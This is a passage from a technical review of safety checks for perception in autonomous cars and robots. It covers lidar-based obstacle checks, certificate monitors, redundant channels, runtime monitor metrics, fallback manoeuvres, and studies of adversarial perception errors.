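Seo and colleagues' version, which uses disagreement alone, failed slightly more often than the version that also counts randomness, although they say theirs had the lowest failure rate. The version that counts randomness achieved its lower rate by leaving more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. The version that uses disagreement alone is the better compromise, but it replaced more than a third of the robot's actions and still failed in one run out of five.

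They also tested it on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it fall. They replayed 50 command sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the plain one.

Disagreement between the networks is only an indirect sign of error. They learn from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong prediction, as the image classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues tested did. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar situation doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction occurs, so their assumptions don't hold under an attack on the camera image.

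A new safety rule normally requires engineers to calculate *V* again. *AnySafe* (2025) instead trains one filter for many rules, and the user gives it an image of the outcome to avoid. The filter still relies on the world model's predictions.

Latent safety filters suit failures that people can recognize but can't write a formula for, and that engineers can safely record examples of, such as a spilled bag or a fallen tower. A collision with a person is a poor fit because engineers can define it by distance and can't collect real examples. A robot that handles objects near people could therefore use a latent filter for spills and a separate check with worst-case limits for contact.

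## Giving the check its own evidence

Error bounds and worst-case limits can't protect a car from an object that its perception system has missed. To catch such an object, the check needs information about the road that hasn't passed through the neural network.

A second, simpler program can search the raw sensor data for obstacles. Or the main software can give the check selected sensor readings as evidence that the road is clear. Some companies build a second complete perception system, which costs the most but can also interpret lane markings and signs.

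### Finding obstacles by their slope

*Perception Simplex*, whose first version called the design Synergistic Redundancy, runs a conventional lidar program called Depth Clustering alongside the network. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers that point at different angles. On a flat road, two neighbouring beams land at almost the same height, so a line between the points they hit is nearly horizontal. If they hit the back of a car, the line is steep. The program marks a point as part of an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10°.

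Because the rule is so simple, the paper can calculate how tall an object must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. The result holds under three conditions:

- Beams that hit a solid object within range return to the sensor. Fog, smoke and dust can violate this condition, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The object is wide enough for a beam to hit it. For the main lidar in Waymo's public driving data, this means about 18 cm at a distance of 75 m.
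- At least one beam hits the ground in front of the object. That lidar's first ground point is 6.7 m away, so closer objects require extra sensors mounted lower on the car.

The program doesn't classify what it finds, because the car only has to stay out of occupied space to avoid a collision, whatever occupies it. The design tolerates obstacles that appear too close, since they only make the car brake early, but it needs a strict limit on how much farther away an obstacle can appear than it really is.

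The safety layer then compares the two sets of detections. If the network has also detected an obstacle, the layer does nothing. If the network has missed it and the car might hit it before it could stop, the layer applies the brakes.

This comparison tests what the network detects, but not how the car drives. In the paper's example, a deer jumps into the road. The safety layer brakes while the network misses the deer and releases the brakes once the network detects it, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be safer than the alternatives, and the safety layer can't evaluate that.

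For the same reason, the design might not have prevented the Tempe crash, which the paper cites as motivation. Uber's software detected the woman but mispredicted her path, so comparing detections would probably have revealed no missing object.

### The speed limit behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the car is slow enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Let *D* be that distance minus a safety margin, *a* the car's braking and *L* the delay before it brakes. The highest safe speed is

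$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

In the paper's simulator, this gives a maximum speed of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) for a stationary car ahead. That speed implies a *D* of only about 21 m, although the lidar has a range of 100 m. The simulated lidar has 32 beams, which are far apart at long distances. The lidar in Waymo's data has 64 beams in a narrower vertical range, and the program could detect any obstacle at least 0.5 m high within 75 m. With the same brakes and a *D* of 75 m, the formula would allow about 33 m/s (120 km/h).

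The table shows how the simulated car's limit changes with the conditions.

| Conditions | Highest speed with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| As in the paper: braking at 7.5 m/s², delay of 0.01 s | 17.7 m/s |
| Delay of 0.3 s | 15.7 m/s |
| Wet road, with braking at 4 m/s² | 12.9 m/s |
| Haze that reduces the lidar's range to 10 m | 12.1 m/s |

The 0.01-second delay is too short even by the paper's own measurements, in which obstacle detection alone took up to 0.038 seconds. A real car also has to wait for the next lidar scan and for its brakes to build up pressure.

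The haze figure uses the paper's rule of thumb that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In dense fog the simulated lidar would reach 1 m, short of its first ground point, so there would be no guarantee at any speed. The car therefore needs a measurement of the lidar's current range to set its speed limit. The paper leaves that measurement to other work, so visibility becomes another value that the check uses without verifying.

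The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away. It doesn't cover a car that pulls out from a side street.

### Tests on recordings and in a simulator

*Perception Simplex* tested the lidar program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were far enough away to meet the ground-point condition and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye and found no obstacle that the program had truly missed. In 153 cases they concluded that Waymo's label was inaccurate, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into two obstacles.

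This is a good result, but the 7,565 successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the count includes the same vehicle in successive frames. The number of separate encounters was much smaller. The researchers also judged their own program's apparent mistakes, and the test didn't include bad weather.

The researchers ran 2,400 simulator tests with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. In a third of them, they deleted that vehicle from the network's output. For comparison, they also tested a car that braked as soon as the run began. At starting speeds below 17.7 m/s, the results with the vehicle deleted matched those with immediate braking, and the only collisions were ones that braking couldn't prevent, such as when the car started at 15 m/s just 10 m from the obstacle. Above that speed, the car crashed more often with the vehicle deleted than with immediate braking.

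False alarms received much less testing. In one scenario, a car started at 1 m/s with an obstacle in the next lane, and the safety layer caused some extra braking with little effect on speed. This result is weak evidence about highway traffic. At ten scans per second, even one dangerous false detection per million scans would cause unnecessary braking about every 28 hours.

Depth Clustering has further steps that reduce false detections, but the mathematical analysis covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. A later noise filter could remove a real obstacle that this step had found, so the full program has a weaker guarantee than the step itself.

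### Making the main software show its evidence

In Certified Control, designed by Chow and colleagues, the main software does the difficult interpretation. It must give a small monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, sensor readings that support it and, where necessary, an interpretation of the readings. The sensors cryptographically sign each reading, so the main software can select which readings to include but can't forge them.

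To drive straight ahead, the software submits lidar points from beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks three things:

1. The points span the width and height of the lane.
2. They include every row of beams that falls within the lane.
3. No horizontal gap between them exceeds a set size.

If the software leaves out the points on an obstacle, it creates a gap and the monitor refuses the certificate.

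This solves the problem of falling snow, which a simple monitor can't distinguish from an obstacle. The main software can use any filter to remove the snowflakes, because enough beams still pass between them to show that the lane is clear. If the filter also removes a real obstacle, the monitor detects the gap where the obstacle blocks the beams.

Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale racecar. They dropped paper confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor correctly approved the certificate when the road was clear. They then used plastic cables to imitate fallen branches and altered the main software to mistake them for snow. The monitor rejected the resulting certificate. These demonstrations show that the method can work, but they don't give a failure rate.

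The monitor has 82 lines of code, while the software that prepares the certificate has 2,231, even without a neural network. Each check takes tens of milliseconds. The smallest obstacle the monitor can rule out depends on the permitted gap between points. One setting rules out objects at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, but only those at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At that distance, the check would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A smaller gap requires more points and a longer check. The vertical gaps depend on the lidar, so a horizontal parking barrier can fall between two rows of beams.

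The certificate has an advantage over Depth Clustering when readings are missing. If a dark object absorbs the laser beams, Depth Clustering finds no obstacle, so the car may continue. The certificate would have a gap where the object is, so the monitor would reject it.

A follow-up design may lose some of this advantage. In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues (2021) require the certificate to cover the whole view ahead and represent the sky and anything out of range as points at infinite distance. An object that absorbs the beams could then look like open sky, unless the sensor can tell the two apart.

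Their monitor also checks how the main software has grouped points into objects. Points in one object must be close together and move at similar velocities, and points labelled as road must be at ground level. It then checks that no object is within stopping distance.

One of their simulated scenarios, based on the Tempe crash, has a bicycle crossing the road. The monitor detected that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have triggered emergency braking. This check doesn't depend on identifying the object as a bicycle, so the changes in classification that caused errors in Uber's software wouldn't have affected it. But the monitor can raise a false alarm when a surface is almost edge-on to the lidar, because neighbouring points on the surface are then far apart. It also doesn't account for sensor noise.

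### Checking lane lines

Lane lines are harder to verify than clear space, because a bright stripe in a camera image may be paint or a reflection. In the lane-following version of Certified Control, the certificate contains the camera image and the two proposed lane lines, drawn as curves in a top-down view.

The monitor first checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (3.7 m) on US freeways. It then converts the lines to the camera's view and compares them with edges and bright areas in the image. The best match must lie on the proposed line and be strong enough.

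Chow and colleagues applied these tests to recorded drives with OpenPilot. The monitor caught several wrong lane detections, each of which OpenPilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. The monitor also refused some certificates because other cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. A check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 30 m/s travels more than 5 m. In the racecar tests, the researchers put extra tape in the wrong places to confuse a simple lane detector, and the monitor rejected every wrong result.

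They also considered a dashcam video in which a Tesla nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a band of reflected sunlight for a lane line. The detected lines failed the geometric test, but a reflection at a more plausible angle might pass both tests. The researchers therefore added lidar points to the certificate to show that the lines lie on the ground. When they raised one strip of tape on a platform so that it looked like a normal lane line to the camera, the monitor rejected it.

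The main software still supplies the ground's position to the monitor without supporting evidence. It also supplies the conversion between the camera's view and the view from above. An error in either could make the monitor's result wrong, so both belong on the list of trusted values.

### When full channels disagree

A second full perception system can both detect obstacles and interpret the scene. But when the two systems disagree, the car needs a rule for deciding which to follow.

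The most cautious rule is to brake whenever any system reports a danger. With three sensors, this makes unnecessary braking three times as likely, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025). If the car brakes only when all three report one, a single failed sensor can prevent necessary braking. The two-out-of-three vote described earlier avoids both problems.

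Voting works for yes-or-no questions, but three systems will almost never draw exactly the same lane. Averaging doesn't solve the problem. If two systems locate the centre of the lane correctly and the third places it 3 m to the left, the average is 1 m to the left.

Mobileye now uses a rule called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary and fallback systems each predict where the lane is, and the guardian checks whether the primary's prediction is valid. If it is, the car follows the primary; otherwise, it follows the fallback. For yes-or-no questions, this gives the same result as a majority vote.

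| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right or wrong | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right, after an unnecessary switch |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right or wrong | Wrong |

The combined system produces a wrong result only if at least two systems fail. According to a theorem in Mobileye's presentation slides, it follows that if each system fails with probability at most ε, the combined system fails with probability of order ε². The theorem requires independent failures, and as calculated earlier, even a small share of errors common to more than one system can remove most of the benefit.

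Independence is easier for braking than for lanes. In Mobileye's braking example, a camera is the primary, radar is the guardian and lidar is the fallback. But automotive radar generally can't detect painted lines, so at least two of three lane systems would probably have to use the same kind of sensor. The guardian also needs a definition of "valid". If the definition is too strict, the car keeps switching between systems, and if it is too loose, the car follows a wrong lane.

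Designers can reduce disagreements between the channels by combining their data earlier, but this makes the channels less separate. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several such designs and finds that a single backup view of the surroundings is sensitive to false alarms. Combining the two systems' estimates of free space reduces that sensitivity, but developers may then make the two systems dependent on each other.

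*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines two of these approaches. Several AI models each produce their own list of objects, and a perception path without AI serves as a fallback.

A full second channel costs far more than an 82-line monitor because it needs its own sensors, software and testing. Separate channels might reduce the amount of test data needed, but that saving depends on the channels being independent. A more certain benefit, described in Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, is that the company can also use its camera channel in driver-assistance products.

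### Which errors get through

The table compares the designs in five situations, based on how each one works. It assumes that the lidar certificate covers the lane ahead and that the three full channels use different sensors.

| Situation | *Perception Simplex* | Lidar certificate | Three full channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network misses a stopped car | Brakes | Refuses | Correct if the other two detect it |
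| The network detects a person but mispredicts their path | Does nothing | Refuses once the person is in the lane ahead | Correct if the other two predict the path correctly |
| An object absorbs the lidar beams | Does nothing | Refuses because of the gap | Correct if the camera and radar detect it |
| A paper bag lies in the lane | Brakes if the network leaves it out | Refuses if the bag is large enough | May recognize that it is harmless |
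| Widely spaced cones close the lane | Allows the car between them | Allows the car between them | Correct if two recognize the closure |

A monitor that checks only geometry brakes unnecessarily for the paper bag, because a bag and a fallen rock can leave gaps of the same size in a lidar certificate and the monitor has to treat them alike. Checking only for obstacles can also approve a plan that should be rejected. The space between the cones is clear, so the check approves a plan to drive through it, as some Waymo cars did in the San Francisco Bay Area.

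Geometric checks can't interpret other signals either. A lidar can locate a traffic light but can't detect whether it is red, and a geometric check treats a police officer directing traffic as just an obstacle. Developers can design the system not to operate in some of these situations. The example traffic-jam system in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* hands control to the driver before construction sites. But the car has to recognize the construction site in time, which a geometric check can't do either.

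Each design also adds a rule that the car depends on. In *Perception Simplex*, this rule determines whether the network has already detected an obstacle. If the network misses a real obstacle but reports a false one in the same place, the safety layer may count the real one as detected. With full channels, an error in the rule for choosing between them can cause the car to discard a correct answer.

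Both lidar designs are also vulnerable to an attacker who sends false laser signals into the sensor, which can create readings that look real. *Perception Simplex* excludes such attacks from its guarantee, and cryptographic signatures don't help because the sensor signs whatever it measures.

### The case for covering obstacles alone

A check that can't read traffic lights can still prevent serious crashes. *Perception Simplex* surveys four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (a barrier that cushions impacts). Simple geometric methods can detect such large, solid objects well. The fourth was the Tempe crash. Four crashes are a small sample, but they suggest that missed obstacles deserve priority.

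The benefit depends on the sensor's detection range. A car travelling at 30 m/s that starts braking 21 m from a truck still hits it at about 24 m/s. The car could stop in time with the 64-beam lidar, which has a longer detection range.

By contrast, Waymo's school-bus citations and its latest closed-lane incidents involved no collisions, but there were too few of them to show that breaking traffic rules is safe. The rules also prevent situations that a collision check can't fix. Suppose a car runs a red light at 15 m/s and another car appears 10 m ahead from behind a building. Even if the first car immediately brakes at 7.5 m/s², it reaches the other car's path at about 31 km/h.

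There is therefore a strong case for a geometric check, as long as nobody treats it as a check on the whole driving task. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, want companies to be open about where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. For a geometric check, a company can state the smallest obstacle, the highest speed and the worst visibility for which the car will stop. The company needs separate evidence that the car obeys traffic lights and stays out of closed lanes.

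## Monitoring the trusted module and choosing a fallback

The car still relies on its main software for everything that a geometric check can't interpret. A runtime monitor examines that software's inputs, internal values or outputs during operation and warns when a result may be wrong. The warning helps only if the car can then do something safer than carry on.

### What a monitor can examine

**Operating conditions.** The simplest monitor compares measurements such as position, speed and weather with the limits the developers designed for. Engineers can write these limits as explicit rules and verify them. The monitor misses every error that happens within the limits.

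**Unfamiliar input.** Other monitors are meant to estimate how far an image lies from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects that many of them measure the network's uncertainty or the distance between its internal features, neither of which is the same as unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to error, because networks get some unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong.

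*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested monitors that reject suspicious images, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of the good ones. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in everyday photographs similar to its training data. With three unfamiliar-input monitors, it found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the accepted images. A fourth monitor, trained on examples of the detector's own failures, compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model. It raised the figure to 84.5%, but in images with rain, snow or fog the rise was only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

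When a detector misses an object completely, there may be no detection to receive a low confidence score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested this with a lidar detector and recorded drives. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. The highest detection score in the frame predicted these errors worse than guessing (AUC 0.44). They suspect this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them gets a high score.

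A monitor can flag objects that flicker in and out or keep changing class, as the woman in Tempe did in the perception output. This check misses errors that stay the same over time. A monitor can also compare different models' answers, as *Connected Dependability Cage* does, though its evaluation so far is only qualitative.

Yatbaz and colleagues' own monitor checks the detector's internal values over several frames for warning signs. Using several frames instead of one raised the AUC from 0.686 to 0.704. At the setting that catches 95% of the frames with a missed object, the monitor also raises an alarm in 76% of the other frames. In 1,000 frames from their test, that would mean about 145 correct alarms and 643 false ones. At a setting that catches only half of the frames with a missed object, the false-alarm rate falls to 24%. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor as supporting evidence,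 not as an alarm on its own.

The hardest case for all these monitors is an input that looks familiar but produces a confident wrong answer. Suppose a person in dark clothes is standing on an ordinary street at night, and the detector keeps reporting an empty road as the car approaches. The car is within its operating limits, the image resembles thousands in the training data, and the output never changes. Only a monitor trained on similar failures, or one with separate evidence, has much chance of catching the error.

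### Counting what a monitor gains and costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to the monitor. In the simplest version, every wrong output counts as equally dangerous and every rejected correct output as equally costly. The following invented results come from 1,000 images:

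| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Perception is right | 640 | 160 |
| Perception is wrong | 110 | 90 |

The safety gain is 90/1,000 = 0.09, the residual hazard is 110/1,000 = 0.11, and the availability cost is 160/1,000 = 0.16. The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to 0.20, the hazard without a monitor.

Rejecting 250 images at random would still remove a quarter of the errors, for a safety gain of 0.05. The engineer should therefore also calculate the share of accepted images that are wrong. In this example, the monitor lowers that share from 20% to 14.7% (110/750), while random rejection would leave it at 20%.

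### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors:

- The conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation, measured by other sensors, lie within the normal range for an approach.
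- The input monitor checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail (entropy) and number of edges are unusual compared with the training images.
- The behaviour monitor checks whether the network's internal values lie within the ranges recorded for correct detections.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network's result for an image counted as wrong if it missed the runway, located it too imprecisely or reported a false one. The last column is calculated from the published results.

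| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Behaviour | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Conditions and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Conditions and behaviour | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
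| Input and behaviour | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their safety gains nearly add up. But the gains of monitors that reject at random also nearly add up. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images the module got wrong, for a safety gain of 0.097. They also rejected 41% of all images, and random rejection at that rate would have given a gain of 0.082. On these images, only the behaviour monitor was clearly selective, while the conditions and input monitors did little better than chance.

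The input monitor did much better when the researchers corrupted the images. With the lightest random noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of images, and the monitor rejected all of those. It also rejected nearly every image the network got right, so it was detecting bad conditions rather than individual errors. The monitor was less reliable with a medium "frosted" blur. The network was wrong on 38.6% of those images, and the monitor rejected less than a sixth of the errors.

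The behaviour monitor, by contrast, failed along with the network. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors.

Per-image scores can also misrepresent a monitor's effect on the vehicle. In 53 simulated runs, Guerin and colleagues had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars in front of a car whose monitor could trigger an emergency stop. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.187 and an availability cost of only 0.065 when scored per image. But at the level of the vehicle, it prevented only about four of eight accidents, and its availability cost was 0.80.

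The consequences differ because a single false alarm ended the run. Each run had 220 frames, so if each frame independently had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, only 11% of runs would have no false alarms.

### Judging whether the error matters

Many perception errors are harmless, such as missing a parked car far from the planned path, and a car that stopped for every error would hardly move. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng et al., 2024) presents SPARQ, a network that classifies the current plan as safe, risky or safety-critical given a perception error. Its inputs are the scene, the plan and a separate perception monitor's description of the error, such as the position and speed of a missed car.

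To create training examples, they removed a vehicle from a recorded scene and let a planner choose paths. They then put the vehicle back and scored each path against seven ranked rules, starting with avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

Tests of SPARQ used Las Vegas recordings from the nuPlan dataset and compared it with worst-case methods. Two of these methods reject a plan if it crosses any area the missed vehicle could reach. The "game" method assumes both vehicles steer towards a collision. The table shows the results for safety-critical plans.

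| Method | Safety-critical plans caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Reachable area, constant speed | 92% | 35% |
| Reachable area, changing speed | 99% | 30% |
| Two-vehicle game | 94% | 23% |

SPARQ caught as many of these plans as the constant-speed method, with far fewer false alarms. But it missed 8% of them, compared with 1% for the most cautious method. The scores also come from simple forecasts in which other vehicles keep to their lanes and pedestrians walk at a constant velocity. A plan that is dangerous only if the undetected car swerves could therefore count as safe in both training and testing.

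If SPARQ rejects the plan, it searches the alternatives for a better one, and it can rate about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds. In one example, it avoided an undetected car by changing lanes. In another, it found no safe plan and chose to pass the car by driving off the road. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report how often the recovery plans succeed.

### The monitor's verdict is also taken on trust

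SPARQ can't detect a missed car by itself. In the tests, it was given the car's true position and speed, which a real perception monitor would have to estimate. The monitors by Yatbaz and colleagues and by Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't provide these estimates, because they indicate only that something has probably been missed, not where it is. If a better monitor correctly located 80% of dangerous missed cars and SPARQ recognized the danger in 92% of those cases, together they would catch about 74% of dangerous missed cars.

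The monitor's output therefore belongs on the list of trusted values. The monitor can share the module's errors, for example if both learned from the same faulty labels. A monitor that uses the network's internal values can fail when those values are corrupted, as the behaviour monitor did under heavy noise. An attacker may also fool the monitor and the module at once, as with the denoiser-based detector described earlier.

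Training the monitor on different data or giving it a different sensor reduces this overlap. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes separate sensors as very effective at exposing inconsistent results, but mainly for tasks that involve geometry. Engineers also have to retest the monitor whenever the module or the planner changes, because the errors that remain with a better controller can be the ones the monitor is worst at catching.

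Rather than add a second monitor, which would also need checking, designers can measure how often the first one misses failures and give the vehicle a fallback that doesn't use the suspect module. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) do both in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. While perception appears reliable, their controller uses perception estimates with an error bound. At every step it also keeps a backup plan that relies only on simpler measurements and ends in a "recovery set", where the vehicle can stay safe without the failed module. For example, a drone that has landed in an empty field no longer needs to detect obstacles.

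Conformal prediction sets the monitor's alarm threshold from recorded examples of perception failures. This limits the probability of an undetected failure, provided that new failures resemble the recorded ones. If the monitor misses a failure, the vehicle keeps following the wrong estimate and never uses the backup. The method also assumes that the simpler measurements are always correct. The designer still has to trust a few basic sensors and a measured miss rate, but that is easier to justify than trusting an entire perception network.

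### Braking, slowing, handing over or continuing

A fallback is meant to bring the vehicle to what regulators call a minimal risk condition, which usually means that the vehicle has stopped. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is only the least risky state available and may still be unsafe. The right fallback depends on the fault, the surroundings and what still works.

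| Fallback | Suitable when | Main danger | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to a stop in the lane | An obstacle is probably close ahead | A collision from behind, or a blocked road | Brakes and basic steering |
| Slow down | The alarm is unconfirmed and there is some room ahead | The car may be too close to stop later | Brakes and basic steering |
| Hand over to a person | The car has stopped or has plenty of time | The person misunderstands the situation or reacts too late | An attentive driver, or remote staff with video and a radio link |
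| Continue under tighter limits | The fault is known and affects only part of the system | The fault is worse than the diagnosis suggests | Sensors good enough for the reduced speed or area |

Pulling over to the shoulder is often better than stopping in a lane, but the car has to find a free space and steer into it, which it may not be able to do if perception has failed. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

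Handing over control takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m before the driver acts. Kröger and Brettin point out that a remote operator may also have to look after several vehicles, and may have to act suddenly after a long period with little to do. The vehicle may also be stopping because it lost its radio link, in which case the remote operator can't help.

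A car that continues under tighter limits avoids blocking the road. For instance, if the camera network becomes unreliable but the lidar still works, the car could slow to a speed at which the lidar program in *Perception Simplex* guarantees that it can stop. The car might also have to avoid junctions with traffic lights.

### What waiting for confirmation costs

Because monitors raise so many false alarms, designers may want to confirm an alarm before the car brakes hard. At ten frames per second, waiting for five alarms in a row takes about half a second, during which the car keeps moving. Successive frames tend to share their errors, so waiting filters out fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent.

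Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and the monitor first raises an alarm about an obstacle 45 m ahead. Braking at 7.5 m/s², the car needs 26.7 m to stop, which leaves 18.3 m, or 0.92 seconds, to confirm the alarm. The table compares a car that keeps its speed until the alarm is confirmed with one that immediately starts slowing at 3 m/s².

| Time to confirm | Keeps its speed, then brakes hard | Slows at 3 m/s², then brakes hard |
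|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops 18 m short | Stops 18 m short |
| 0.5 s | Stops 8 m short | Stops 13 m short |
| 1 s | Hits at 18 km/h | Stops 7 m short |
| 1.5 s | Hits at 48 km/h | Stops 2 m short |
| 2 s | Hits at 65 km/h | Hits at 20 km/h |

Uber's one-second suppression of braking in Tempe used up time in the same way. Slowing immediately preserves most of the stopping distance, and a false alarm then causes a few seconds of moderate braking. This approach still needs a good monitor, because a car that slowed for three-quarters of all frames would be useless.

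*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models (2024)* describes a control method in which a fast detector flags anomalies and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the situation is dangerous and which fallback to use. Until the slower model responds, the robot follows a path that keeps open every fallback available when the anomaly was flagged, which generally makes it slow down. The guarantee that these fallbacks stay available depends on the slower model responding within a fixed time.

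### Why no fallback is safe everywhere

Stopping is the usual fallback, but *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of cases where it caused problems. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets in North Beach. In 2026, a driverless car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew. The reports can't show how often stopping does harm, because nobody counts the crashes it prevents.

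The storm and the North Beach case also show a problem that tests of a single car will miss. A monitor for operating conditions can stop many cars at once, because they all encounter the same storm or lose the same network, and ten stopped cars can close a neighbourhood.

A stop can also last much longer than the false alarm that caused it. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after the vehicle's own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. Under a 2024 ISO standard, resuming always requires a person.

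For a drone, even rejecting a doubtful option can be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested an emergency landing system that opens a parachute wherever the drone is if the monitor rejects every landing site. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 when scored by how well it recognized unsafe sites, but only 0.108 when scored by where the drone would actually come down. It sometimes made the outcome worse by rejecting the only good site.

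Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each situation and make sure, before any alarm, that it will be available. A car approaching a long tunnel, for example, could check its sensors while it can still pull over. On a fast road without a shoulder, it could keep a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, so that it can slow gently instead of braking hard in front of the traffic behind.

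## Deciding whether the check may be relied on

A safety manager, an outside assessor or a regulator eventually has to accept or reject the system. Developers often present a perception score as evidence, such as the share of pedestrians their software detects in a test set. But a system can score very well and still have a safety check that approves dangerous plans.

### Why a good perception score is not enough

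Most scores give an error the same weight whether or not it changes what the car does. Missing a parked car behind a fence lowers the score as much as missing one in the lane.

The developers of RSS define a measure based on decisions instead. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the quality of action *a* when the true state is *s*, and let π(*s*) be the best action in that state. The car has only an estimate $\hat{s}$, so it chooses π($\hat{s}$). The estimate is good enough if the chosen action is nearly as good in the real situation as the best one:

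$$Q(s, \pi(\hat{s})) \ge Q(s, \pi(s)) - \epsilon$$

The sensing system may break this condition with probability at most δ. Developers can set several pairs of ε and δ to allow mild mistakes fairly often but severe ones almost never.

Under this measure, an error doesn't matter if the car would have acted the same way without it. In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead, a 5 m difference in the vehicle's sideways position determined whether the car had to brake. So the RSS developers measure sideways position in lane widths, and errors in distance along the road as a percentage of that distance. They consider it unrealistic to locate a vehicle at 150 m to within 10 cm with reasonably priced sensors, but feasible to estimate its distance to within 10%.

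RSS uses this measure for comfort and counts missed dangers and ghosts separately for safety. An engineer can also apply the same comparison to a safety check, by asking whether the check gives the same verdict on the estimate as on the true state. The RSS developers measure sensing on recordings of human drivers, because they expect any reasonable driving policy to have little effect on what the sensors encounter. That assumption may not hold for a check. In simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, retraining the controller made the same monitor less effective.

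Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, tested how good a perception score can be when the car still crashes. They used two planners in five simulated traffic scenarios, and altered the list of vehicles that each planner received. Their search had three steps:

1. Delete one vehicle at a time from the list, to find the vehicles that the car would hit if perception missed them.
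2. Find the shortest gap in detection that still causes a collision.
3. Make small random changes to the errors, and keep those that raise the perception score while the car still crashes.

The search found collisions in all five scenarios. Most of the error sequences scored above the 99th percentile of a leading detector's scores on real recordings. In a left turn across traffic, the car crashed under a sequence that scored 0.98 out of 1. Perception missed the other vehicles in only one of 390 detections, with an average position error of 6 cm and an average orientation error of about 2°. Perception had to be worse to cause a crash when the car was following another in a lane, where the best-scoring sequence that caused one scored only 0.81.

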